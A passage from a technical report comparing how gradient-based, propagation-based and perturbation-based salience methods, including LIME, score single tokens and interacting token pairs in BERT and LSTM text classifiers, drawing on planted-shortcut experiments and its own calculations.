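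*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) gives a cleaner example. It explains the output of a small, simple transformer (the type of network BERT also uses) that adds whole numbers. A minus sign should contribute nothing until a number follows it. For the tokens "-" and "5", the separate effect of the "5" was small and most of its score came from its interaction with the minus sign, which the score alone would not have shown.

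Comparisons depend on order as well. "The sequel is better than the original" praises the sequel, but swapping the two nouns reverses the judgement without changing which words the sentence contains. Suppose a classifier that judges opinions of the sequel is undecided when either noun is missing. Deletion then gives the two nouns the same scores in both sentences, each time in favour of the predicted label. Readers of the heatmap can still work out which noun is praised, because they know what "better than" means. The classifier might also guess the missing noun, as a person could with "The ___ is better than the original". Deleting "sequel" would then barely change the output, however much the comparison mattered.

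Sentence order seems to matter little in classifying whole film reviews. Hill and colleagues rearranged the sentences of IMDB reviews, and the output of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, changed fairly little. However, moving whole sentences leaves every comparison, negation and rating such as "3 out of 10" intact, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier relies on word order within a sentence.

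### How strong is the case against single-token scores?

The argument that single-token scores cannot reveal a pair has four steps:

1. A salience method gives one number to each token.
2. On the same text, a classifier that needs both tokens and a classifier that treats them as independent cues can get identical numbers.
3. Someone who has only the numbers cannot know which kind of classifier they describe.
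4. The numbers therefore do not reveal that the two tokens work together.

The table proves the second step for the Shapley value, and the example of two independent cues that each add 1 proves it for leave-one-out deletion. It is hard to see how another method could avoid this limit. Even with two tokens, a complete description needs three numbers: the effects of a, b and both together. Two scores cannot hold three independent numbers without some trick, such as hiding an extra number in the decimal places. With 20 tokens, there are 20 scores and 190 pairs. Gradient-based methods may divide an interaction between its tokens in different proportions, and LIME fits a weighted sum, but both still give each token one score.

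Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove a more general result for a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. This version can answer every question about a set of possible models only if none of those models contains an interaction. As a practical check, they propose training a model that only adds up a separate effect for each feature and seeing whether it predicts as well as the original. If it does, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. They say the gap in performance between the two models is extremely large for language and vision tasks, though the experiment they highlight as evidence uses pictures of birds.

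The third step is easier to dispute, because a developer never has only the scores. A developer can also read the text, recognise "3" and "10" as a rating, and run the classifier again. Anyone who sees the same two nonsense words highlighted in several texts can probably guess the rule. A review of 200 tokens contains 19,900 pairs, far too many for a person to examine. If both tokens of the important pair have top-ten scores, there are only 45 pairs to check, and if they have the top two scores, there is one.

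This reply seems good, though limited. It means that single-token scores can lead a developer to a pair, but the developer has to discover the connection between the tokens another way. Bastings and colleagues recommend a gradient-based method to BERT users who want to know whether a simple token combination could determine the label. This is compatible with their concession about interactions if the recommendation is about finding the tokens in a combination. They did not evaluate methods designed to account for interactions, but they say this would be worth doing.

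The reply fails when a pair's scores are near zero, because the developer then has no reason to test those tokens. The planted shortcuts rarely test this case, since each text contains only one copy of the pair and neither token has a substitute. But a natural review might say "3 out of 10" in the first line and again in the last, so deleting any one of those tokens leaves one complete rating. Leave-one-out deletion could then give every token in both ratings a score of zero, even if the classifier relied only on those ratings.

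## Gradient-based methods on single tokens and pairs

Leave-one-out deletion has to run the classifier again for every token it removes. Gradient-based methods need much less computation, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, while deletion shows the effect of removing the whole token. For some pairs, but not all, this difference changes which tokens rank highest.

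### From a gradient to a score

BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The gradient of the classifier's output with respect to that vector is another 768 numbers, each giving how fast the output changes as the matching number in the vector increases. Ranking tokens by salience requires one number per token, so every method has to reduce the gradient to a single number. In the formulas below, g is the gradient for one token and x is the token's vector.

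The gradient norm combines the sizes of the components and ignores their signs:

L1 norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₇₆₈|

L2 norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₇₆₈²)

Both versions measure sensitivity. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the vector moves. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. Bastings and colleagues note that other researchers have called it unsuitable for this reason.

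The gradient mean keeps the signs:

gradient mean = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇₆₈) / 768

The mean of a token's gradient reflects the effect of raising all 768 numbers in the token's vector by the same small amount, which has no obvious meaning for a word. Components with opposite signs also cancel. With two-number vectors, a token with the gradient (3, −3) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 4.2, while a token with the gradient (0.1, 0.1) has a mean of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.14. The mean ranks the second token higher, although the output is 30 times as sensitive to the first.

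Gradient × input multiplies each component by the matching number in the token's vector:

gradient × input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g₇₆₈x₇₆₈

It estimates how far the output would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. The score is negative if the output would rise instead.

Integrated gradients drop that assumption. The method starts with a baseline vector b in place of each token, moves all the tokens towards their real vectors in equal steps, and averages the gradient over the steps:

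integrated gradients = (x − b) · (average of g along the straight line from b to x)

With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in output between the real text and the baseline. The method is meant to handle saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero even though the token matters.

### AND, OR and exclusive-or

The differences are easiest to see when each token is a single number, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Three of the two-token cases from the previous section then become formulas:

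- AND: x₁x₂
- OR: 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)
- Exclusive-or: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ for AND, 1 − x₂ for OR and 1 − 2x₂ for exclusive-or. When both tokens are present, it is 1, 0 and −1, respectively. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages this gradient as both tokens rise together from 0 to 1, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

| Case | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
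|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| OR | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Exclusive-or | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Neither the gradient norm nor integrated gradients is better for pairs in general. The gradient norm gives the exclusive-or pair a high score, but the pair's gradients cancel out when integrated. For the OR pair, the gradient norm is zero because either token is enough, so a small change to one has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients give this pair a high score because they include gradients from earlier on the path, before the output saturates.

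Gradient × input gives the same scores here as leave-one-out deletion, and integrated gradients give the same scores as the Shapley value, because each formula is linear in each token separately. With this linearity, integrated gradients match the Shapley value for any number of tokens, since averaging along the path gives every set of other tokens the same weight as in the Shapley formula. Integrated gradients therefore cannot distinguish AND from OR, just as the Shapley value cannot.

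Real networks are not linear in each token. Baniecki and colleagues use the example x₁ + x₁x₂², which outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Gradient × input gives (2, 2), which adds up to twice the output. Integrated gradients give (4/3, 2/3), and the Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2). Deleting the first input lowers the output by 2 and deleting the second lowers it by 1, yet gradient × input scores them equally. Because of the square, the function is steeper at x₂ = 1 than between 0 and 1, so applying the slope at 1 to the whole interval overstates the second input's effect.

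### Results on the planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tested all of these methods on their planted shortcuts. The table shows each method's precision@k. Integrated gradients here explain the logit and use 100 steps.

| Classifier and method | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: ordered | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: ordered | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: ordered |
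|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | .99 | .99 | 1.0 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.0 |
| BERT, gradient mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 | .41 | .45 | .44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 | .69 | .50 | .47 |
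| BERT, integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | .79 | .27 | .14 | .28 | .47 | .27 | .36 | .46 | .18 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.0 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
| LSTM, gradient mean | .28 | .23 | .28 | .25 | .27 | .20 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.0 | .76 | .92 | 1.0 | .35 | .81 | 1.0 | .68 | .88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.0 | .72 | .83 | .99 | .67 | .80 | 1.0 | .95 | .95 |

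The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM, and vice versa, so someone who chose a method by testing it on an LSTM would pick the wrong one for BERT. The gradient norm finds nearly every planted token in BERT, but only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's pairs. Gradient × input always finds single planted tokens in the LSTM and does well on ordered pairs, but it often fails at both in BERT.

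Filippova and Ebert's claim that single tokens are easy to find is false for several of these configurations. On BERT, the gradient mean finds the single token less than half the time on all three datasets, and so does gradient × input on two of them. On the LSTM, the gradient norm is nearly perfect on the single token in film reviews but drops to .37 on Toxicity. The claim is true of the gradient norm on BERT, and of gradient × input and integrated gradients with a suitable baseline on the LSTM.

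A method that does well on single tokens can still do poorly on pairs. On IMDB, integrated gradients with a [MASK] baseline scores .99 on the single token but .62 and .61 on the two kinds of pair. On the same dataset, the LSTM's gradient × input score falls from 1.0 to .35 when the rule needs a context token.

On the LSTM, ordered pairs are usually easier to find than context pairs, even though their rule is the most complicated. Gradient × input scores .92, .81 and .88 on ordered pairs, against .76, .35 and .68 on context pairs. The BERT gradient norm is also slightly better on ordered pairs, but the other BERT methods show no consistent pattern. Ordered pairs may be easier because each of their tokens is the leading token in half of the examples, whereas "contoken" never determines which label applies. Nobody has tested this explanation. Finding both tokens more often also doesn't mean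 that these methods detect their order.

The L1 and L2 norms gave almost the same results, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 seldom changed integrated gradients by more than a few hundredths. How the gradient was condensed mattered far more. Bastings and colleagues say this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only 12–13% of single planted tokens in SST2 with the gradient mean and an averaged form of integrated gradients. This probably explains part of the gap, but the gradient mean found 41% in Bastings and colleagues' own experiment, so something else must have differed too.

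### Near misses and buried tokens

Mean rank distinguishes methods that narrowly miss the important token from methods that rank it far down. On Toxicity, the LSTM's gradient norm and BERT's gradient × input have similar precision on the single token (.37 and .41), but their mean ranks are 2 and 33. A developer who reads the top three highlights would usually find the token with the LSTM's gradient norm. BERT's gradient × input places the token lower, on average, than a random ranking would in the LSTM's version of the text.

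The BERT gradient norm also looks better by mean rank. Its lowest precision is .87, for context pairs in IMDB, but the mean rank there still rounds to 2, the best possible value, so planted tokens outside the top two places must nearly always be just below them.

For context pairs in IMDB, the LSTM results change order depending on the measure:

| Method on the LSTM, IMDB context pairs | Precision | Mean rank |
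|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | .67 | 118 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | .50 | 22 |
| Gradient × input | .35 | 212 |
| Random ranking | .01 | 161 |

Integrated gradients have the highest precision, but the gradient norm is more useful to someone willing to read the top tenth of the ranking. Gradient × input ranks the lower of the two tokens further down than chance would. A method that was insensitive to a token would rank it near the middle on average, so this low rank suggests that the token often gets a strongly negative score.

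The single-token results for BERT support the same conclusion. A token that a method finds has rank 1, so the published precision and mean rank give the average rank in the texts where the method misses the token. For gradient × input on SST2, this average is (17 − .29) / .71, or about 24.

| Dataset | Precision | Mean rank | Mean rank when not first | Approximate text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
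| SST2 | .29 | 17 | 24 | 21 |
| IMDB | .59 | 106 | 257 | 239 |
| Toxicity | .41 | 33 | 55 | 53 |

The text lengths come from the LSTM's random rankings, and BERT's token lists are somewhat longer. Even so, when gradient × input does not rank the planted token first, it seems to rank it close to last. The method apparently gives the token a large score, but often with the wrong sign.

The gradient mean on BERT behaves similarly. On IMDB it ranks the single token first in 41% of texts, and the token's average rank in the others is about 223. The gradient mean's failure is usually explained by positive and negative components cancelling, but this cancellation is more likely to be partial than complete. The planted token would then have a large gradient, and the remainder after cancellation would be large enough to put the token at one end of the ranking, but with a more or less arbitrary sign.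 Complete cancellation would leave the token in the middle of the ranking, with a precision near chance.

Ranking the tokens by the absolute value of their scores would test this, since precision should rise sharply if the sign is the problem. Bastings and colleagues ranked these methods by signed scores because they wanted a high score to mean support for the prediction, and their tables contain no absolute version. Misses may also be more common in long texts, which would raise the average rank in the calculation even without sign errors. This matters most for Toxicity, where text lengths vary widely.

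### Why the results reverse

Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that the gradient norm works better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. The gradient can then reach the input without passing through every calculation in between, which could make it less noisy. They did not compare networks with and without these connections.

The hypothesis alone cannot explain the reversal. On BERT, the gradient norm, the gradient mean and gradient × input all start from the same 768 gradient values per token. Since one of these methods reaches a precision of .99, noise in those values cannot be the reason the other two fail. The same argument applies to the LSTM, whose gradients yield a precision of .51 on SST2's ordered pairs when reduced to a norm, but .92 when multiplied by the input. The way each method turns a token's gradient into a single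 score must account for much of the difference.

The norm probably misses a token that the LSTM uses. Gradient × input had a precision of .92 on the LSTM, so it placed both tokens of the pair in the top two in at least 84% of the texts. That would be strange if the LSTM had learned to use only one of them.

Gradient × input multiplies the length of the gradient, the length of the token's vector, and a factor between −1 and 1 for how closely the two point in the same direction. The norm uses only the length of the gradient. A long vector can have a large effect on the output even when the gradient is small, and the norm would then underrate the token. The planted tokens' vectors may be unusually long, since the LSTM's ordinary vectors come from GloVe, a ready-made collection. If so, gradient × input would favour the planted tokens. This is conjecture, because Bastings and colleagues don't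 report the lengths.

Saturation is another possible explanation, but we can rule out one form of it. When a classifier is 99.9% sure of a label, its probability curve is very flat, and the gradient of the probability is about a thousandth of the gradient of the logit. This shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. As expected, Bastings and colleagues got almost the same results for the gradient norm and gradient × input whether they explained the probability or the logit. For the gradient mean on BERT, precision differed by up to .04. In theory those two rankings should also be identical, so rounding or some undescribed step in the calculation may have contributed to the difference.

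For integrated gradients the choice does matter, because the factor changes along the path. Explaining the probability gives extra weight to the points where the classifier is undecided. With a [MASK] baseline on BERT, this lowered single-token precision from .99 to .80 on IMDB and from .69 to .27 on Toxicity.

Saturation can also occur inside the network, as in the OR example, which would affect some tokens more than others. This could explain why the gradient norm on the LSTM misses one token of a pair. It is probably not the main problem on BERT, because integrated gradients should then do better than the gradient norm, and they do much worse.

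### Layer normalisation and the zero baseline

On BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and gradient × input have identical precision on all nine test sets, and their mean ranks differ by at most 1. Averaging over a hundred points on the path gave the same ranking quality as using only the last point. On the LSTM, the two methods differ clearly, with precisions of .67 and .35 on IMDB's context pairs.

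Layer normalisation, a standard part of BERT, offers a likely explanation. It subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the result by their standard deviation:

y = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Halving every number in x also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so y hardly changes. If the path of integrated gradients shrinks the vectors just before they enter such a layer, the rest of the network receives almost the same input, and the output barely changes, until the vectors are nearly zero.

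If scaling the input down to a fraction α leaves the output unchanged, the gradient at the scaled input is the original gradient divided by α. Integrated gradients averages these gradients over the path, which multiplies each token's original gradient by the same positive number, about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. Each integrated gradients score is therefore the gradient × input score times that number, so the two methods rank the tokens identically.

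This explanation also accounts for two other BERT results. With a zero baseline, it made no difference to precision whether integrated gradients explained the logit or the probability. If the output is constant along the path, so is the slope of the probability as a function of the logit, which then scales all the scores equally and cannot change the ranking. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 also made no difference. The output must change somewhere between the real text and the zero baseline, but if the whole change happens extremely close to zero, even 1,000 equal steps may miss it.

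However, BERT adds vectors for each token's position and input segment to the word's own vector before the first normalisation. The argument holds if the path shrinks the whole sum. If it shrinks only the word's own vector, the position and segment vectors stay the same, so the normalised result changes along the path. Bastings and colleagues don't say which vectors they used. A programming error that kept the input fixed along the path could also produce the same coincidences. One could settle this by halving the input vectors and checking whether the output changes, or by checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real text and the baseline.

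If the explanation is correct, it also helps to explain why gradient × input does so badly on BERT. The method estimates the effect of shrinking a token's vector, and layer normalisation cancels exactly that effect. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much of the total gradient × input score survives when it passes backwards through the normalisation:

surviving share = 1 − variance / (variance + ε) = ε / (variance + ε)

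If the variance is a thousand times ε, only 0.1% of the relevance survives normalisation. This has been called a relevance collapse. The gradient norm avoids the problem because it also includes changes in the vector's direction, which normalisation does not remove. The remaining relevance scores keep their signs, so a planted token with a large positive or negative score could still rank at the top or bottom.

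The results for other baselines fit this explanation only partly. Moving from the vector for [MASK] to the vector for a word changes the direction as well as the length, so normalisation does not keep the output constant. Integrated gradients with this baseline beat the zero baseline on most of the test sets. The path from [PAD], the token that fills up short texts, also changes direction, but the [PAD] baseline's precision on SST2's ordered pairs is only .14, close to chance. On the single token in the same dataset it scores .79, higher than [MASK]. A classifier normally learns to ignore padding, so the [PAD] vector may be a poor stand-in for a missing word, but this would not explain why it works so well on SST2's single token.

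### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues also proposed a fix for gradient × input, based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that Hao applied to his hand-built networks. LRP gives each unit a share of the output score in proportion to its contribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP's governing principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer should add up to the output score.

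Gradient × input breaks this principle in transformers, both at the normalisation layers and in attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and the weights also depend on the tokens, so a token influences the result through its content and through its effect on the weights. In the AND case, where the output is x₁x₂, gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor, so the scores sum to 2 when the output is 1.

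The repair treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing gradients. It leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged and takes only a few extra commands. Ali and colleagues tested each half of the repair separately on transformer classifiers for film reviews. In one test, they started from a text of placeholders and restored the tokens from the highest score to the lowest, measuring how quickly the correct label's probability rose. In the other, they replaced tokens with placeholders, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero, and measured how much the output changed.

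| Method | Restoring tokens, SST2 (higher is better) | Restoring tokens, IMDB (higher is better) | Replacing tokens, SST2 (lower is better) | Replacing tokens, IMDB (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient × input | .847 | .920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | .855 | .911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation constant | .907 | .935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
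| Both constant | .908 | .939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from the repair for layer normalisation, which supports the idea that layer normalisation is a major problem for gradient × input. But the unrepaired method was far better than random here, and close to the best on IMDB, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse that leaves almost nothing to rank. The classifiers may explain some of the difference. The SST2 classifier had an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 93.1% for the BERT classifier of Bastings and colleagues. The tests also measure the overall order of the tokens, not whether two particular tokens are at the top.

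Ali and colleagues also compare methods visually on a positive sentence from SST2 that contains the name "eastwood". One attention-based method highlights the name strongly, while theirs gives it little weight and highlights words such as "best". They regard this as a more general strategy for recognising positive sentiment. It may be, but the explanation is supposed to establish whether the classifier uses that strategy. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this kind of argument from plausibility.

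Treating attention weights as constants can hide one token of a pair. Suppose that "contoken" affects the prediction only by making the classifier attend to "zeroa". If the weights are constant, the calculation leaves out that influence, and "zeroa" gets all the credit. In the AND case, where x₁ stands for the attention weight and x₂ for the content, the scores change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which add up to the output but leave out half of the pair. A real classifier may also pass information about "contoken" through the content, so "contoken" may still get some credit.

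AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the credit differently. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that it also passes relevance through the attention weights to the calculations that produced them. When the model multiplies two quantities, each gets half the relevance, so the AND case gives (1/2, 1/2). AttnLRP still takes little compute, because it can run as gradient × input with modified rules for the backward pass, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows.

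The equal split depends on how the network arranges its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

The same weakness affects pairs. If a network computes OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the rules for sums and products give the tokens relevances of (1/2, 1/2). If it computes the same function as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), they get (0, 0), because the product is zero and has no relevance to pass on. AttnLRP can therefore find or miss a pair of interchangeable tokens depending on details of the network that don't affect its predictions.

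You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out deletion on BERT classifiers by calculating how closely each method's scores correlated with the effects of hiding individual tokens.

| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −.05 | .00 |
| AttnLRP | .22 | .25 |
| Ali and colleagues' approach, with constant attention weights | .52 | .26 |

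The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients agree with the method's poor results on planted shortcuts in BERT. On SST, ignoring the attention weights brought the scores much closer to the deletion results than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP accounts for more of the model's computation. You et al. think the rule for softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights, introduces errors because it relies on a linear approximation. Changing this rule in the middle and later layers helped most.

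These correlations measure success on pairs only indirectly. Deletion gives high scores to both tokens in an AND case, so it is a reasonable standard for planted shortcuts, but it gives zero to interchangeable tokens. The correlation also covers every token in a review, and most of these may act more or less independently. A method could miss "contoken" in every text that contains it and still correlate well on ordinary reviews. Neither Ali and colleagues nor You and colleagues tested planted pairs, so it is unknown whether either form of LRP would match the gradient norm on BERT.

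In a much smaller network, a transformer that Baniecki and colleagues trained to add whole numbers, AttnLRP gave opposite-signed scores to a minus sign and the "5" after it, although the two tokens act together. Ranking by signed score would therefore put one near the top and the other near the bottom. Ranking by absolute value would keep them together but would no longer show which tokens support the prediction.

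## Perturbation-based methods on single tokens and pairs

A perturbation-based method uses only the classifier's outputs, so layer normalisation and badly reduced gradients cannot spoil its scores. In exchange, it has to run the classifier many times, and someone has to decide what a text with missing tokens should look like. The planted-shortcut experiments include one such method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

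In an early demonstration, LIME exposed a shortcut in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier had an accuracy of 94%, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts had the label "atheism". Because the word could predict the label by itself, the example provides little evidence about whether LIME finds important pairs.

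### How LIME scores tokens

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the original software does with a text:

1. It makes many copies of the text, 5,000 by default, and removes random words from each. It first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws the words.
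2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label.
3. It gives each copy a weight that is higher the more words the copy still contains.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities. Each word has one coefficient, which counts only in the copies that contain the word. These coefficients are the salience scores.

If a copy keeps a share q of the distinct words, its weight is:

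weight = exp(−(1 − √q)² / (2ν²))

With the default width, ν = .25, a copy that keeps 90% of the words has a weight of .98, one that keeps half has a weight of .50, and one that keeps a tenth has a weight of .02. The fit in the last step minimises the weighted squared error plus a small penalty on large coefficients.

The original LIME software removes every occurrence of a word at once, so if a review repeats its rating of "3 out of 10", both occurrences of "3" are removed together. If the second rating were "three stars", removing "3" would leave it in place, but LIME removes so many words at once that some copies of the review would lack both ratings anyway.

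Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a weighted sum may not describe a classifier faithfully if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained. A shortcut that requires both of two tokens is non-linear in this way.

### Why a pair is harder to find

The following calculation is this report's own. It simplifies LIME by keeping each token independently with probability 1/2 and giving all copies the same weight. With enough copies, a token's coefficient is then:

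coefficient = average output when the token is kept − average output when it is removed

Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for the planted label whenever the shortcut is complete. When the shortcut is broken, the classifier uses the remaining words instead. Its average output is then g, and keeping one particular sentiment word raises the output by b.

For a single-token shortcut, the output is 1 when the planted token is kept and averages g when it is removed, so the token's coefficient is 1 − g. The sentiment word changes the output only in the half of the copies that lack the planted token, so its coefficient is b/2.

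For a pair, keeping "zeroa" completes the shortcut only if "contoken" is also there, which happens half the time. The average output is therefore (1 + g)/2 with "zeroa" and g without it, so its coefficient is (1 − g)/2. "Contoken" gets the same coefficient. The shortcut is now broken in three quarters of the copies, and the sentiment word matters in all of those, so its coefficient rises to 3b/4.

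| | Each planted token | Sentiment word | With g = b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token shortcut | 1 − g | b/2 | .50 against .25 |
| Two-token shortcut | (1 − g)/2 | 3b/4 | .25 against .375 |

When the planted rule uses a pair of tokens instead of one, each planted token's coefficient halves and the sentiment word's grows by half, so the ratio between them falls to a third of its value. In the numerical example, the single planted token ranks above the sentiment word but the paired tokens rank below it, although the classifier always follows the planted rule in both cases.

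In this model, a single planted token never ranks below another word. The output is a probability, so g + b/2 is at most 1, and b/2 is therefore at most 1 − g. But when g = 1/2, the members of a planted pair rank below any word whose effect b is greater than 1/3. Tokens in longer combinations get even smaller coefficients. If a classifier needed all four tokens of "3 out of 10", each would get a coefficient of .06 in the numerical example, against .47 for the sentiment word.

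LIME's actual sampling rule and weights change the coefficients, but the sentiment word still gets the largest one. Mardaoui and Garreau derived exact coefficients for a classifier that outputs 1 only if certain words are all present, and the fallback classifier is a sum of such functions. For a long text with g = b = 1/2 and equal weights on all copies, their formula gives about .225 for each word in the pair and .35 for the sentiment word. With the default weights, the values are nearly equal, at .26 and .28.

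The weights help because they favour copies that resemble the original, which usually contain both planted tokens. If each token stays with probability q, and g and b do not change, the coefficients are q(1 − g) for each member of the pair and (1 − q²)b for the word. In the example, each member of the pair has a larger coefficient than the word once q exceeds about .62. A developer could therefore look for pairs by choosing a smaller width ν, but changing ν has side effects. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" counts against the prediction when ν is about .1 and in favour of it when ν is above .2. They know of no principled way to choose ν.

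Bastings and colleagues set the width to 25. The original software multiplies the distance by 100, so a width of 25 there is equivalent to .25 on the unscaled distance. They don't say whether their implementation also multiplies the distance. If it doesn't, all copies count almost equally and the less favourable figures apply.

LIME can sometimes find a pair of important words. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a classifier that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". When all three words are present, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out deletion gives each a score of zero. In theory, LIME's coefficients for a long text with default settings should be roughly .57 for "food" and .20 for each of the other two. In 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME's scores closely matched the theory. "About"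 and "everything" ranked below "food" but above the words that the classifier ignored, which scored near zero. LIME found the pair because this classifier doesn't also rely on sentiment words.

Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested measuring how well the weighted sum fits the copies and showing the result to the user. A poor fit could warn the user that tokens interact. In the simplified model with no fallback (g = b = 0), a weighted sum explains all of the variation in output for a single-token shortcut but only two thirds for a pair. A poor fit would not show which tokens interact, though, and ordinary interactions such as negation would also worsen the fit.

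### LIME on the planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tried LIME with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies of each text and with different ways of removing tokens. The table shows precision for 3,000 copies in which UNK, the token for unknown words, replaces each removed token. The mean rank is in brackets.

| Classifier | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: ordered | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: ordered | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: ordered |
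|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .98 (1) | .88 (7) | .77 (5) | .99 (2) | .77 (97) | .71 (56) | 1.0 (1) | .59 (77) | .78 (21) |
| LSTM | 1.0 (1) | .84 (6) | .85 (4) | 1.0 (1) | .66 (82) | .80 (40) | 1.0 (1) | .85 (8) | .66 (33) |

LIME finds the single planted token almost every time in both kinds of network, so it is a safer choice than any one gradient-based method for someone who does not know which kind they have. Its precision is lower on pairs in all twelve cases. For every pair on BERT, LIME does better than integrated gradients but worse than the gradient norm, which needs much less compute.

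The fallback calculation predicts both the near-perfect results on single tokens and the drop on pairs, but it does not correctly predict how the missed tokens rank. In the model, both members of a pair have the same positive coefficient, so a missed token should rank just below a few strong sentiment words. The mean ranks for context pairs on BERT are numerically far too high to fit this prediction.

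The published figures allow a rough check. With a precision of p, at least a share 2p − 1 of the texts have a rank of 2, and the other texts account for the rest of the mean:

| Pairs in BERT | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: lowest possible average rank when LIME misses a token | 23 | 209 | 93 |
| Ordered: lowest possible average rank when LIME misses a token | 9 | 95 | 45 |

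The texts average about 21, 239 and 53 words in the LSTM's input. BERT's token lists are longer, averaging at least 92 tokens for Toxicity, since another method has a mean rank of 92 there. In context pairs, LIME seems to rank the token it misses near the bottom of the list, which suggests a strongly negative coefficient. In ordered pairs, the figures are compatible with a rank in the middle of the list.

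A negative coefficient would mean that removing the token tends to raise the probability of the planted label. This could happen if a lone "contoken" in a heavily masked text pushed BERT towards the other label. The complete pair would still determine the prediction, but most of LIME's copies do not contain it. BERT is sensitive to both tokens, since the gradient norm finds them. As with gradient × input, ranking by absolute value would show whether the sign is the problem. Misses in the longest texts could also inflate the averages.

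### Sampling noise and bias

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of copies grows, the scores settle on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. LIME can therefore miss a token for two reasons. The scores from a particular run may be far from their final values, which is noise and goes away with more copies. The final values may also rank another word first, which is bias and remains however many copies are used.

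The table averages the published precisions for UNK over the three single-token test sets and over the six test sets with pairs.

| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, single tokens | .82 | .98 | .99 |
| BERT, pairs | .60 | .74 | .75 |
| LSTM, single tokens | .94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LSTM, pairs | .65 | .77 | .78 |

Much of LIME's error with 100 copies comes from noise. The average IMDB review has more than 200 tokens, so LIME has to estimate more coefficients than it has outputs to fit, and the fit has a unique solution only because LIME penalizes large coefficients. Surprisingly, LIME still finds BERT's single planted token in 91% of these reviews.

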